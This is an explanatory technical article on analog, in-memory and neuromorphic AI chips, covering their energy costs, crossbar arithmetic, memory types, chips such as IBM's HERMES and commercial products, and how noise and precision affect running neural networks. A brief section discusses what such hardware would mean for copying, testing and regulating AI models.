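# Analog, field-programmable analog and neuromorphic hardware for AI, and what it would change for safety

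## What analog, mixed-signal and neuromorphic computing are

Analog computing uses continuously varying physical quantities, such as voltage or current, instead of coded digits. Neuromorphic computing is a looser term for chips whose organisation copies features of the brain. Engineers have worked on both for decades, mostly outside mainstream AI, which runs almost entirely on digital processors such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The main argument for building other kinds of hardware is that they could use less energy, and it starts from how digital chips use theirs.

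### The arithmetic of a neural network and what it costs

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. During training, the developer runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Inference means using the trained network, normally with the weights frozen. During inference, a language model produces one token (a word or a piece of one) per step.

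Most of the work in both phases is a single operation, the multiply-accumulate: multiply an input by a weight and add the result to a running sum. A unit with inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_{ij}$ computes

$$y_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\, x_i$$

and a layer does this for many units at once, which amounts to multiplying a vector by a matrix. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million multiply-accumulates, and it holds exactly as many weights. So when an ordinary dense model writes text for one user, it uses each weight about once per token. The chip fetches the weight, multiplies with it, and must fetch it again for the next token.

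A GPU uses much more energy fetching a model's weights than computing with them. Billions of weights do not fit next to the multipliers, so the GPU keeps them in separate memory chips beside the processor. In *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026) use figures of 11.68 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each bit moved out of that memory on Nvidia's H100 GPU and 0.52 picojoules for each floating-point operation. At those rates, a 16-bit weight takes about 187 picojoules to fetch and about 1 picojoule to use, since a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. For a model with 7 billion weights, fetching takes roughly 1.3 joules per token and arithmetic takes 0.007 joules. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) gives 2.24 joules for the same fetch, assuming the low-power memory found in mobile devices.

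The ratio of about 180 is accurate only to within a factor of about three. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) collects older figures in which a 64-bit read from the stacked memory that GPUs use takes 250 to 450 picojoules, or 4 to 7 picojoules per bit, well below the H100 coefficient. (Lee works for SK Hynix, which makes such memory.) The paper's figures also show that between the 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre generations of chip manufacturing, the energy of a 32-bit arithmetic operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules, while that of a read from ordinary off-chip memory stayed at about 1,300.

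The energy needed to fetch data depends heavily on how far away the memory is. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) cites measurements on an old 65-nanometre process in which one read from off-chip memory uses as much energy as 200 multiply-accumulates, and one read from SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself, uses as much as 6. The gap between far and near memory appears smaller on modern GPUs, where *TokenJoule* (2026) estimates that an off-chip access uses roughly 8 times the energy of an access to the memory nearest the multipliers.

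All of this assumes one fetch per multiplication, and data centres avoid that wherever they can. A server that answers many requests together reads the weights once for the whole batch. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, write the bytes that a dense model must read per token as

$$A = \frac{M_W}{B} + K\,L$$

where $M_W$ is the size of the weights, $B$ the number of requests in the batch, $K$ the stored data per token of history and $L$ the length of that history. With 180 requests in the batch, the H100 coefficients put fetching a weight and multiplying by it at about the same energy per token. The term $KL$ does not shrink this way, because each conversation has its own history. It also does not shrink if a chip computes inside the memory that holds the weights, which is a real limit on what such chips could save in long conversations.

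Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, explain that arithmetic is often the bottleneck when a model reads a prompt, because it processes all the tokens at once, much as in training, but memory is the bottleneck when it writes an answer, because it produces one token at a time. Digital designers have also tried to reduce data movement through the design of the chip itself. In Google's TPU, data flows through a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, which lets the chip reuse each fetched value more than 100 times, according to Jouppi (2025) in *Architectures for the AI Era*.

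Even so, data movement still accounts for a large share of energy use. Delestrac, Miquel and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing GPU Energy Consumption in Data Movement and Storage*, calibrated an energy model on an Nvidia A100 and attributed up to 84% of the GPU's dynamic energy (the part above its constant draw) to moving and storing data, with the share depending on the workload. On these numbers, computing where the weights are stored should help most on a small device with a single user and least in a busy data centre.

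### Four separate properties

A digital chip represents a value as a string of bits, and its circuits treat each bit as either high or low. An analog circuit represents a value directly as a voltage or current, so twice the current means twice the number. A mixed-signal chip does part of its computation in analog circuits and the rest in digital ones. Nearly everything sold or described in papers as an "analog AI chip" is mixed-signal.

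In-memory computing means performing the arithmetic in the memory cells that hold the weights, so that the weights do not move. Its best-known analog form is the crossbar, a grid of wires with a programmable conductance $G_{ij}$ at each crossing. The chip applies the inputs as voltages $V_i$ on the rows. By Ohm's law each crossing passes a current $G_{ij}V_i$, and currents that meet on a column wire add up, so the column carries

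$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

This is the weighted sum from before, done for the whole matrix in one step.

Definitions of in-memory and near-memory computing differ. Ma and Patterson use "processing-in-memory" for small digital processors on the same piece of silicon as the memory, and "near-memory" for logic on a separate piece close by. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, call a chip near-memory when its computing units sit next to small blocks of SRAM, and reserve "in-memory" for designs where the storage element itself takes part in the computation. This narrower definition of "in-memory" is more useful for analog chips, because the physics of the memory cell affects the result only in those designs.

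"Neuromorphic" is the most loosely used of these terms. It covers chips that copy the brain's use of spikes (brief pulses that a unit sends only when an internal state crosses a threshold), its mixing of memory with computation, or its ability to learn while running. Carver Mead, the American engineer behind the idea in the 1980s, meant analog circuits. Today the term also covers digital chips, and Katti and colleagues apply it to IBM's HERMES, a crossbar chip that doesn't use spikes.

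Terms such as analog, mixed-signal and neuromorphic describe different properties of a chip: how it represents a value, where the weights sit, when its units compute, and whether it can change its own weights. The terms therefore don't form a single scale from the GPU to the brain. Some hard-to-classify chips show how little one can infer about the other properties from knowing one of them.

| Chip | Represents values as | Weights sit in | Units compute | Learning on the chip |
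|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERMES (IBM), an analog crossbar | Mixed-signal | The cells that multiply | On every pass, no spikes | No |
| Loihi 2 (Intel) | Digital | On-chip SRAM | When spikes arrive | Possible |
| NorthPole (IBM) | Digital | On-chip SRAM | On a fixed schedule, no spikes | No |
| BrainScaleS-2 (Heidelberg University) | Mixed-signal | On-chip SRAM | Continuously, with spikes as output | Possible |
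| A chip with one model's weights fixed at manufacture | Usually digital | The circuit itself | On every pass, no spikes | Impossible |

Loihi 2, probably the most misdescribed of these, is a spiking chip but fully digital, so its contents can be copied as exactly as any file. NorthPole takes only one idea from the brain, keeping memory next to computation. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) describes a server with 16 NorthPole cards running a language model of 3 billion weights. Each card has 192 megabytes of on-chip memory, about 3 gigabytes in all. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 1.5 gigabytes, so its weights can stay on the chips. A model several hundred times larger would need far more memory, so this approach is unlikely to scale to it cheaply.

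BrainScaleS-2 has analog neurons, but Katti and colleagues list its memory as SRAM, which holds bits. An engineer can copy those bits perfectly to a second chip and still get somewhat different behaviour, because the analog parts of two nominally identical chips differ slightly. The owner of the chip with fixed weights, by contrast, cannot load a new model onto it, but the factory can make any number of identical copies from the same digital design. Arguments about safety often confuse whether a model is fixed in a device with whether it is unique to that device.

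### Converters

A crossbar computes little besides weighted sums. A neural network also needs other operations between its layers, which designers usually do digitally, and the chip has to store intermediate results and send them elsewhere. Analog signals also pick up a little noise at every stage, which would accumulate over dozens of layers. So nearly every analog chip surrounds its analog part with converters. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns the incoming digits into voltages, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns the resulting currents back into digits.

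An ADC with $n$ bits distinguishes $2^n$ levels, so 8 bits means 256 levels and each further bit doubles the number of levels that the circuit must tell apart. That costs energy and chip area. The saving grace is size. A crossbar with $N$ rows and $N$ columns performs $N^2$ multiply-accumulates but needs only about $N$ conversions on the way in and $N$ on the way out, so the cost of conversion per multiplication falls as $1/N$. (In practice the noise and resistance of long wires limit how large $N$ can get.)

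How much the converters matter depends on the design. *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (2026) models an unbuilt accelerator that computes with light, and estimates that the converters and receiver amplifiers use 67% of the energy, with the ADCs alone using 42%. For HERMES, Katti and colleagues rank converter energy behind the variability of the memory cells and the limited number of weights that fit. Spiking analog chips avoid part of this energy use because a spike either happens or does not, so the neuron's threshold does much of the converting.

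### Why digital won, and why analog is back

A digital circuit restores each bit to a clean high or low at every step, so small disturbances don't build up. A copy of a copy is therefore still exact, and a few redundant bits are enough to detect many of the remaining errors and correct some of them. Hasler (2019), in *Large-Scale Field-Programmable Analog Arrays*, attributes the rise of digital computing mainly to programmability, which let one group build machines and another write the programs, while engineers expected that changing an analog system would require a soldering iron. By her account, that changed in practice only with the first long-term analog memory element, in 1994. As a modern example of the digital advantage, Jouppi says Google chose a number format for its TPUs so that models could train on CPUs, GPUs or TPUs and "all get the same results". This is slightly overstated,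 since rounding depends on the order of additions, but the weights themselves do copy bit for bit. He also warns of silent data corruption, in which a digital machine computes a wrong value and nothing flags it, so engineers have to keep working to maintain exactness.

Interest in analog has returned because digital hardware no longer improves as easily as it did. Until about 2004, smaller transistors also ran at lower voltage, which kept the power per unit of chip area constant, but this is no longer true. Memory has also fallen behind arithmetic. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Neural networks, meanwhile, turned out to tolerate low precision, and many keep most of their accuracy with 4-bit weights. Because the weights stay fixed during inference, a memory that is slow to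 write or wears out with rewriting may be good enough if it can be read efficiently.

### Copying, inspection and supply

Much of AI safety practice depends on digital copies of a model being exact. A developer can test one copy and assume that the result holds for a million others. On other kinds of hardware, it may be unclear whether anyone can still copy the model. If what a network has learned depends on the physical quirks of one device, which Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, a thief cannot simply download it, and its owner cannot back it up. Of the chips in the table, Loihi 2 and NorthPole do not raise this issue. How far the analog chips raise it depends on how much their parts vary.

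Kashif and colleagues argue that neuromorphic systems are harder to "freeze, replicate, or inspect", mostly because their weights keep changing during use. This is true of chips that learn after deployment, but Katti and colleagues report that most neuromorphic processors run models trained elsewhere, so the argument currently applies to a minority of them. Differences between analog chips may matter more, because if two chips with the same weights behave differently, a safety test on one is weaker evidence about the other.

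Finally, governments can oversee AI by controlling the supply of chips and counting the computation used in training, but analog and neuromorphic chips might make both harder. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations as a marker of systemic risk, and Kashif and colleagues point out that a spiking chip does not work in floating-point operations. Several of these chips also come from older factories. Katti and colleagues list HERMES at 14 nanometres and BrainScaleS-2 at 65, against 5 for the H100, so controls that target the most advanced manufacturing might miss them. However, as long as developers train their models on GPUs and only then move them to such chips, the training run still counts towards the threshold.

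## Analog chips that multiply inside their memory

Two cells on one wire are enough to show how a crossbar works in numbers.

### One weighted sum, step by step

Suppose the first input is 0.1 volts and meets a cell with a conductance (the current it passes per volt) of 10 microsiemens, while the second is 0.2 volts and meets a cell of 20 microsiemens. By Ohm's law, the first cell passes 1 microampere and the second passes 4. Both currents flow into the same output wire, and by Kirchhoff's current law (the current leaving a junction equals the current entering it) the wire carries their sum:

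$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 20 = 1 + 4 = 5\ \mu\text{A}$$

If 0.1 volts represents an input of 1, and 10 microsiemens a weight of 1, the circuit has computed 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. A second output wire, connected to the same two inputs through cells of 10 and 30 microsiemens, carries 7 microamperes at the same time.

The sum is correct only if the output wire stays at a fixed voltage, because the current through a cell depends on the voltage difference between its two ends. If the output wire rose by 0.05 volts, the two cells would pass 0.5 and 3 microamperes instead of 1 and 4. Circuits at the end of each output wire therefore hold its voltage steady while they measure the current.

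Real cells also don't obey Ohm's law perfectly, so twice the voltage doesn't give exactly twice the current. HERMES, IBM's crossbar chip, largely avoids this problem by representing an input as the length of a pulse at a fixed voltage. The result is the total charge that arrives, so a pulse twice as long counts as an input twice as large.

### Negative weights, precise weights and large matrices

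A conductance cannot be negative, but many of a network's weights are, so each weight usually gets two cells, one on a wire that adds and one on a wire that subtracts. Suppose the weights are +1 and −2 and the inputs are the same as before. The first weight sets its cell on the adding wire to 10 microsiemens, the second sets its cell on the subtracting wire to 20, and the two unused cells stay near zero. The adding wire carries 1 microampere and the subtracting wire carries 4, so the difference is −3, which is the correct answer.

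*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) also describes a scheme that measures every weight from a common offset. With an offset of 20 microsiemens, a weight of +1 becomes 30 and −2 becomes 0. The output wire carries 3 microamperes, and subtracting the 6 that the offset alone would have produced again gives −3. This can halve the number of cells, but an error in the reference shifts all of the array's outputs together.

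Precision is harder to achieve. A cell with 16 reliably distinct levels stores 4 bits, so a designer can use two such cells for an 8-bit weight. For example, 178 is 11 × 16 + 2, so one cell holds 11 and the other holds 2. Each cell contributes to a separate sum. After both sums are converted to digital form, a digital circuit multiplies the first by 16 and adds the second. The multiplication also makes any error in the first sum 16 times larger.

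*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) reports that some chips with a single bit in each cell can read only as few as 4 rows at a time, to protect the most significant bits. Chips whose cells hold a whole weight have read 512 at a time.

A designer can also measure how far the first cell missed its target and store the correction in further cells. In principle this can continue indefinitely. RRAM-Info's *Tetramem* describes a 2024 paper in which the Californian company TetraMem reported arbitrary-precision arithmetic on its analog hardware. But every extra cell takes up area and usually needs another read and another conversion.

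Array size is limited, so designers split large matrices into tiles. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs fills 256 arrays of 256 by 256. Each output is the sum of 16 partial results, and a converter has to digitise each one before digital logic can add them. That makes 65,536 output conversions per pass, or one for every 256 multiplications.

A chip with enough arrays for the whole model can keep the weights in place. A chip with fewer has to keep moving weights in, loading its arrays with one tile after another. Karfakis and Gupta note that dense memories that keep their contents without power suit the first arrangement, while SRAM suits the second. In a language model's attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier ones, some products involve two matrices that both come from the conversation itself. Karfakis and Gupta leave those products to digital circuits, even when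 the arrays have room for every weight.

### Four ways to store a weight

**Phase-change memory** uses a material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass. In HERMES it is a compound of germanium, antimony and tellurium. A short, strong pulse (125 nanoseconds at 700 microamperes) melts a small region, which then freezes as glass. A longer, weaker pulse turns it back into crystal, and mixtures of crystal and glass give intermediate conductances. A single pulse doesn't reliably produce the intended conductance, so the chip applies one, reads the cell, adjusts the current and tries again, up to 30 times.

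After programming, the conductance drifts. Le Gallo and colleagues give the law as

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

where the exponent $\nu$ differs slightly from cell to cell. With an exponent of 0.05 (an illustrative value), a cell loses about 30% of its conductance between the end of the first minute and the end of the first day. If every cell had the same exponent, the chip could simply scale its outputs back up. But two cells that start out equal and have exponents of 0.04 and 0.06 differ by about 16% after that day, and no common factor corrects both.

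*较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世* (刁, 2026) reports that drift can also be useful in a 40-nanometre phase-change chip from Peking University's Shenzhen graduate school. The chip solves differential equations, using the predictable part of the drift to find a suitable step size. Each step takes 2.12 milliseconds, and the group used the chip to reconstruct the surface of the brain's cortex.

A **resistive memory** (RRAM) cell is a thin layer of oxide between two electrodes. Voltage pulses grow or shrink a conducting path through the oxide. TetraMem's 2024 device used a layer of aluminium oxide on a layer of hafnium oxide, each less than a nanometre thick. It sat above the chip's ordinary transistors. In their simulations, Karfakis and Gupta apply an overall drift correction to phase-change memory but not to resistive memory, though resistive cells also have read noise, imprecise programming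 and some drift.

**Flash** is the memory in phones and USB sticks. Each transistor traps charge on an insulated layer, and the amount of charge sets how well the transistor conducts. The charge stays for years, but writing takes high voltages that slowly damage the insulation.

**Capacitors beside SRAM** compute only the sum in analog, while the SRAM stores each weight as ordinary bits. In a simple version, a cell charges a small capacitor if its weight bit and the input bit are both 1, and leaves it empty otherwise. The chip then connects all the capacitors to one wire, and the charge evens out. If 100 of 256 capacitors are charged, the wire settles at 100/256 of the full voltage. The accuracy depends on how closely the capacitors match, which manufacturers can control well because it depends mostly on their shape and size.

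| Memory | Precision of a weight | Drift | Endurance | Density | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change | Between 3 and 4 bits at best on HERMES | Steady decline, at a different rate in each cell | Better than flash, but finite | High in principle | Adds a special material among the wiring layers |
| Resistive | 4 bits in TetraMem's specification | Mostly irregular changes | Varies widely between devices | High in principle | Adds oxide layers above the transistors |
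| Flash | Several bits | Slow loss of charge | Lowest of the four | High, but hard to shrink further | Needs extra steps and high-voltage transistors |
| SRAM with capacitors | Exact bits, with an inexact sum | None in the stored weight | No practical limit | Low | Standard process |

Endurance matters mainly for training, which changes the weights at every step, so a long training run could wear out a flash array.

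For inference, density matters more. According to Le Gallo and colleagues, chips that combine SRAM with capacitors can hold at most about 10 megabytes of weights in a reasonable area, and they lose those weights when the power goes off. The researchers hope resistive and phase-change cells will eventually hold whole networks on the chip.

### IBM's 64-core chip

HERMES, which Le Gallo and colleagues described in 2022, is old now but still a useful reference because its designers measured whole networks, not just isolated multiplications. IBM made it on a 14-nanometre process with 64 cores. Each core has a 256 by 256 array of cells, and each cell stores a weight in four phase-change devices, two for positive values and two for negative ones. On 63 of the 64 cores, more than 99% of the cells passed the programming test.

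The chip's arrays were programmed with a small image classifier with 1.87 million weights. It had been trained in software, with noise added to the weights so that it would learn to tolerate the chip's errors. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, the chip classified 92.81% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 93.67% for the same network in software. Accuracy fell to 92.23% when only one device carried each weight's value, instead of up to two.

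They also ran a network that predicts the next character of a text. It did slightly worse on the chip than in software, by less than 0.1 bits per character on a baseline of 1.336. A third network, which generates captions for images, has 4.08 million weights and uses all 64 cores. Its average score on the chip was nearly identical to its score in software, but the captions for some images differed.

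These are measured results, with two qualifications. The chip did nearly all the arithmetic, but a separate digital chip on the test board carried results between layers because the links on HERMES couldn't. The accuracy figures and the best-known efficiency figures also come from different modes of operation.

HERMES can process the four combinations of positive and negative inputs and weights in a single read, or one after another, which is slower but more accurate. The single-read mode reaches 63.1 TOPS (trillion operations per second) at 9.76 TOPS per watt. The slower mode, which all the accuracy experiments used, reaches 16.1 TOPS at 2.48 TOPS per watt.

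The other limitation is how few weights fit on a chip. HERMES holds about 4.2 million weights on 144 square millimetres, so a language model with 7 billion weights would need nearly 1,700 chips. NorthPole, IBM's digital chip, has 192 megabytes of plain SRAM, enough for 384 million weights at 4 bits each. That is about 90 times as many weights, on a chip that is far less than 90 times larger. So the density advantage of phase-change memory was still theoretical in HERMES. Le Gallo and colleagues acknowledge that analog chips need denser weights to compete, and suggest placing the devices closer to the transistors or stacking several layers of memory.

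### The Peking and Milan chips solve equations

In January 2026, groups at Peking University and the Politecnico di Milano each reported an analog chip that drew attention as possible AI hardware. Both chips use crossbars to solve matrix problems, which is closer to running the multiplication backwards, and neither runs language models.

Take the two output wires from the worked example, which carried 5 and 7 microamperes, and suppose that the input voltages $x$ and $y$ are unknown. To find them, one has to solve

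$$10x + 20y = 5, \qquad 10x + 30y = 7$$

A feedback circuit can do this without a sequence of steps. Amplifiers sense the difference between the current on each output wire and its target, and adjust the voltages on the input wires to reduce it. If the loop is stable, the voltages settle at 0.1 and 0.2 volts, and the chip reads them as the answer. A digital processor normally needs a number of multiplications and additions that grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so the circuit could avoid a lot of computation.

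Mannocci, Pedretti and colleagues built the Milan chip on a 90-nanometre process (*A fully integrated analogue closed-loop in-memory computing accelerator*, 2026). It has two 64 by 64 arrays of hybrid cells, in which SRAM bits select between resistors on the chip, so the stored values don't drift. The amplifiers and converters are on the same chip.

The group tested it on systems of differential equations, on tracking the trajectory of a sounding rocket, and on calculating the joint angles of a robotic arm. For some of the equations, they split a large matrix into blocks and inverted them one at a time so that a small array could handle a larger problem. The answers closely matched those of digital systems working at the same precision, which is lower than scientific software normally uses.

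The accompanying press release, Politecnico di Milano's *A 'smart' chip that reduces both consumption and computing time* (2026), mentions up to 5,000 times less energy than digital computers, which is what earlier research suggested the approach could achieve. For this chip itself, the university reports lower energy use but gives no number.

The Peking chip uses resistive memory and performs non-negative matrix factorisation. This technique approximates a large table of numbers, such as users' film ratings, as the product of two much smaller tables. Sun Zhong, who leads the group and co-authored the Milan paper, redesigned the circuit so that the hardest part of the algorithm takes a single step.

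Soha's *Trung Quốc phát triển chip analogue nhanh gấp 1.000 Lần* reports that the group trained recommendation systems on datasets comparable in scale to those of Netflix and Yahoo. The group also compressed images to half the storage, with nearly the same quality as high-precision digital computing. It claims its chip is 12 times faster and over 200 times more energy-efficient than advanced digital processors. TechRider, a Romanian technology site, repeats these figures but gives no process node or array size.

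A larger figure, 1,000 times the speed of Nvidia's H100, comes from an earlier paper by the same group on solving matrix equations. According to a summary on Peking University's site (2025), the device could reach this speed "with future improvements".

The earlier paper also addressed precision, the traditional weakness of such circuits. 张 (2026) writes in China's Science and Technology Daily (*矩阵方程求解速度快千倍 国产新型模拟计算芯片问世*) that the group improved precision from about one part in a hundred to one part in ten million, roughly that of a 32-bit floating-point number.

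Anatrix has since turned this work into a product, the AX100. In the company's own tests, the chip solves a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds while drawing about 80 milliwatts, or at most about 8 nanojoules per solution. Zhang doesn't state the size of the matrix, which matters because a digital chip can also solve a very small system quickly.

A language model generates text by multiplying by weights it already has, so it has no such equations to solve. A solver could help with training, however. Second-order methods use the curvature of the error to choose better weight updates, which requires solving matrix equations that developers usually avoid because they take so much computation.

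Anatrix tried a second-order method on two networks with fewer than 3 million weights each, one of them a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It reports that the resources needed to update the weights fell by 56% for the transformer and by 92% for the other network. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) attributes these reductions to "the method tested with the chip", so part of the gain may come from the mathematics and would then also appear on digital hardware.

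### What companies offer in late 2026

The companies closest to mainstream AI use crossbars for ordinary multiplication. Their figures differ a lot in how much evidence stands behind them.

| Product | Weight storage | Stage | Main figures | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCharge EN100 | SRAM with capacitors | Announced May 2025, in early access | Over 200 TOPS at about 8.25 W | Company specification |
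| TetraMem MLX200 | Resistive, 22 nm | First chips made and tested | None for speed or energy | Not applicable |
| TetraMem MLX300 | Resistive, 12 nm | Design sent to the factory, October 2026 | Up to 64 million 4-bit weights; 50 to 80 TOPS per watt | Design capacity; target |
| Mythic | Flash | On the company's product list | 100 times the efficiency of GPUs | Claimed potential |

EnCharge grew out of research at Princeton University, and its EN100 fits on a small card for laptops and other local devices. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, calculates that the chip's specified 200 TOPS amounts to about 24 TOPS per watt. Naveen Verma, the company's chief executive, cites 150 TOPS per watt for chips of this kind when they only multiply matrices. Peddie attributes the difference to the chip's other work, such as moving data and controlling the memory. He also notes that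 EnCharge has published no price, shipments or benchmarks, and that its sources don't give the number format for the 200 TOPS figure.

For language models, the EN100's 32 gigabytes of separate memory matter more than its analog arrays. A model with 7 billion weights at 8 bits takes up 7 gigabytes. Peddie calculates that if the chip has to stream those weights from the separate memory at 68 gigabytes per second, it can generate at most roughly 10 tokens per second for a single user. At that speed the model needs about 0.14 TOPS, less than a thousandth of the chip's specified performance.

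A digital chip with the same memory would have the same limit. In-memory computing avoids moving weights the short distance between the arrays and the multipliers, but here the weights still have to travel the longer distance from separate memory. The EN100 should do much better on image recognition or long prompts, where it can reuse each weight.

TetraMem avoids that long trip by keeping every weight on the chip, which limits the size of the model a chip can hold. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) describes the MLX300, which pairs its arrays with a digital processor and is meant for audio, vision and small language models. The chip holds 64 million weights in 32 megabytes, so even a 7-billion-weight model would need about 110 chips.

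TetraMem had only just sent the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out, so the efficiency figure is a goal for a chip that didn't yet exist. The MLX200 is further along. In May 2026 TetraMem announced that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, had made it and that it had passed its first tests. Evaluation kits were due in the second half of the year.

Mythic has worked with flash cells for longer. Its website, *Accelerate AI Innovation Today*, lists four products and advertises "real-world deployments". Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, told Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, that the analog part is only "a matrix multiplier at the moment". He estimates that it covers 95% of the problem, and Mythic has partnered with Videantis, a German designer of digital processors, to handle the other 5%.

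If the 95% refers to energy, the remaining 5% would limit the gain to a factor of 20 even if the analog part used no energy. To reach the claimed 100-fold gain, the digital part would also have to be at least five times as efficient as a GPU doing the same work.

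## Noise, precision and large models

HERMES lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on a classifier with 1.87 million weights. Language models have thousands of times as many weights. Whether they can run on similar hardware depends on which errors the hardware makes and how those errors combine.

### Where the errors come from

Programming error is the difference between a cell's target conductance and its actual conductance just after programming. It stays the same until the chip reprograms the cell. Read noise changes from one read to the next because charge moves randomly through every cell. Drift, the slow change in conductance after programming, differs from cell to cell, so using one correction factor for all cells removes only part of it.

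Converters also add errors. Suppose a 6-bit ADC, which has 64 levels, covers outputs from −64 to 64. Its levels are 2 apart, which is coarse if most outputs lie between −8 and 8. If the designer narrows the range to ±8, the levels are 0.25 apart, but the converter records an output of 40 as 8. Many designs use one range for a whole array, so a few columns with large outputs make all the others less precise.

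Device variation is the broader term for differences between nominally identical parts, including how fast each cell drifts and how each converter responds.

Averaging four reads halves the read noise but doesn't reduce the programming error, which is the same in all four. However, an engineer can measure a fixed error and partly correct for it. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) simulate fixed errors by drawing one random pattern of weight errors for each simulated chip and keeping it for the whole test.

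### What an extra bit costs

An extra bit doubles the number of levels within the same voltage range, so the circuit can tolerate only half as much noise. Heat sets a lower limit on that noise. On a capacitor $C$ at temperature $T$, the voltage fluctuates by about

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{kT}{C}}$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the fluctuation requires four times the capacitance. Charging the capacitor to a voltage $V$ draws an energy of $CV^2$ from the supply, so the extra bit also costs four times the energy.

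For example, 8 bits over a range of 1 volt puts the levels about 4 millivolts apart. A capacitor of 1 femtofarad has thermal noise of about 2 millivolts at room temperature and takes 1 femtojoule to charge. Keeping the same margin takes 4 femtofarads and 4 femtojoules at 9 bits, and 256 femtojoules at 12 bits. Averaging repeated reads follows the same rule, since halving the noise takes four reads.

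A digital multiplier's energy use grows much more slowly with precision. A simple multiplier forms 64 one-bit products for two 8-bit numbers and 81 for two 9-bit numbers, or 27% more. This is why analog computing looks best at low precision. However, the fourfold rule applies only where thermal noise sets the limit. In low-resolution converters, the switching and control circuits often use more energy than thermal noise alone would require, and an extra bit then takes less than four times the energy.

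### A sum of 1,000 products

It might seem that errors would average out in a large weighted sum. Suppose a crossbar column adds 1,000 products $p_i$, each with an independent random error of 3%. The relative error of the sum is about

$$0.03 \times \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}{\left|\sum_i p_i\right|}$$

If each of the 1,000 products equals 1, the sum is 1,000. The errors partly cancel, leaving a typical total error of $0.03 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.95. That is about 0.1% of the sum, compared with 3% for a single product.

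If each product instead has a random sign, the errors still total about 0.95, but the products mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 32 away from zero. The relative error is then 3%, the same as for one product. If the sum is 5, the relative error is 19%.

Most layers of a neural network have both positive and negative weights, so they are closer to the second case, and adding more inputs doesn't make their outputs relatively more precise. The error can change which token the model chooses when the top candidates have nearly equal scores, but not when one is far ahead.

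When noise changes a token, a language model builds the rest of its text on the changed token. If noise changes one token in a thousand, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one changed token. Many changes would only substitute a harmless synonym, but a wrong digit in a calculation usually matters.

Errors also accumulate through the layers. *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2027) compared the attention patterns of a small 12-layer vision model with and without simulated noise. The patterns stayed similar through the first eight layers, then diverged sharply in the last four.

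### Training a model to tolerate errors

The HERMES classifier used hardware-aware training, in which software perturbs the weights at each step before computing the output. This favours weights that still work when slightly wrong. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues applied the method to convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks in *Hardware-Aware Training for Large-Scale and Diverse Deep Learning Inference Workloads* (2023). In simulations by Karfakis and Gupta, the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% to 61.3% on phase-change memory one day after programming. The published figure for its hardware-aware version is 74.7%.

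The method needs training data and a lot of computation. IBM's analog foundation models, a set of language models made for noisy hardware, took billions of tokens of additional training. Preparing a model for noisy chips can also make it less accurate on chips with little noise. Yao and colleagues trained their vision model for 20% noise, and it scored 69.6% on error-free hardware, while the original model scored 86.3% even with 5% noise.

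Noise lowers the score less with their own method, which compares the noisy model's attention patterns with those of a clean copy during training and penalises the differences. The resulting model scored 79.3% on error-free hardware and 70.1% with 20% noise, where the ordinary method scored 58.9%.

A model can reach a correct answer in an unusual way. On pictures that both versions classified correctly, the conventionally trained version was usually more confident, even though its attention patterns differed much more from the original's.

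### Rescaling and rotating

Another approach takes fewer resources. It changes the numbers that go through the array but keeps the mathematical result the same. Suppose one input is 100, the others are around 1, and a 7-bit DAC has to cover the largest. Its steps are then about 1.6 wide, which loses most of the information in the small inputs. The designer can divide the large input by 10 and multiply its weights by 10. The products stay the same, but the steps shrink to 0.16.

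*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) applies this rescaling to a model's fixed weights. But the larger weights take up more of the available conductance range, so all the other weights in the array have to use smaller conductances, where the same device error does more damage. Karfakis and Gupta found that digital compression methods based on such rescaling fail in most of their analog settings.

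The method rotates the numbers instead. For four outputs of 8, 0, 0 and 0, a suitable rotation gives 4, 4, 4 and −4. The largest value is half as big, so the converter can use a narrower range with finer steps. Digital circuits then reverse the rotation. The weights are rotated before programming, so the arrays themselves don't change. The method also rotates the inputs and subtracts each input's average value, and digital circuits add back that average's contribution exactly.

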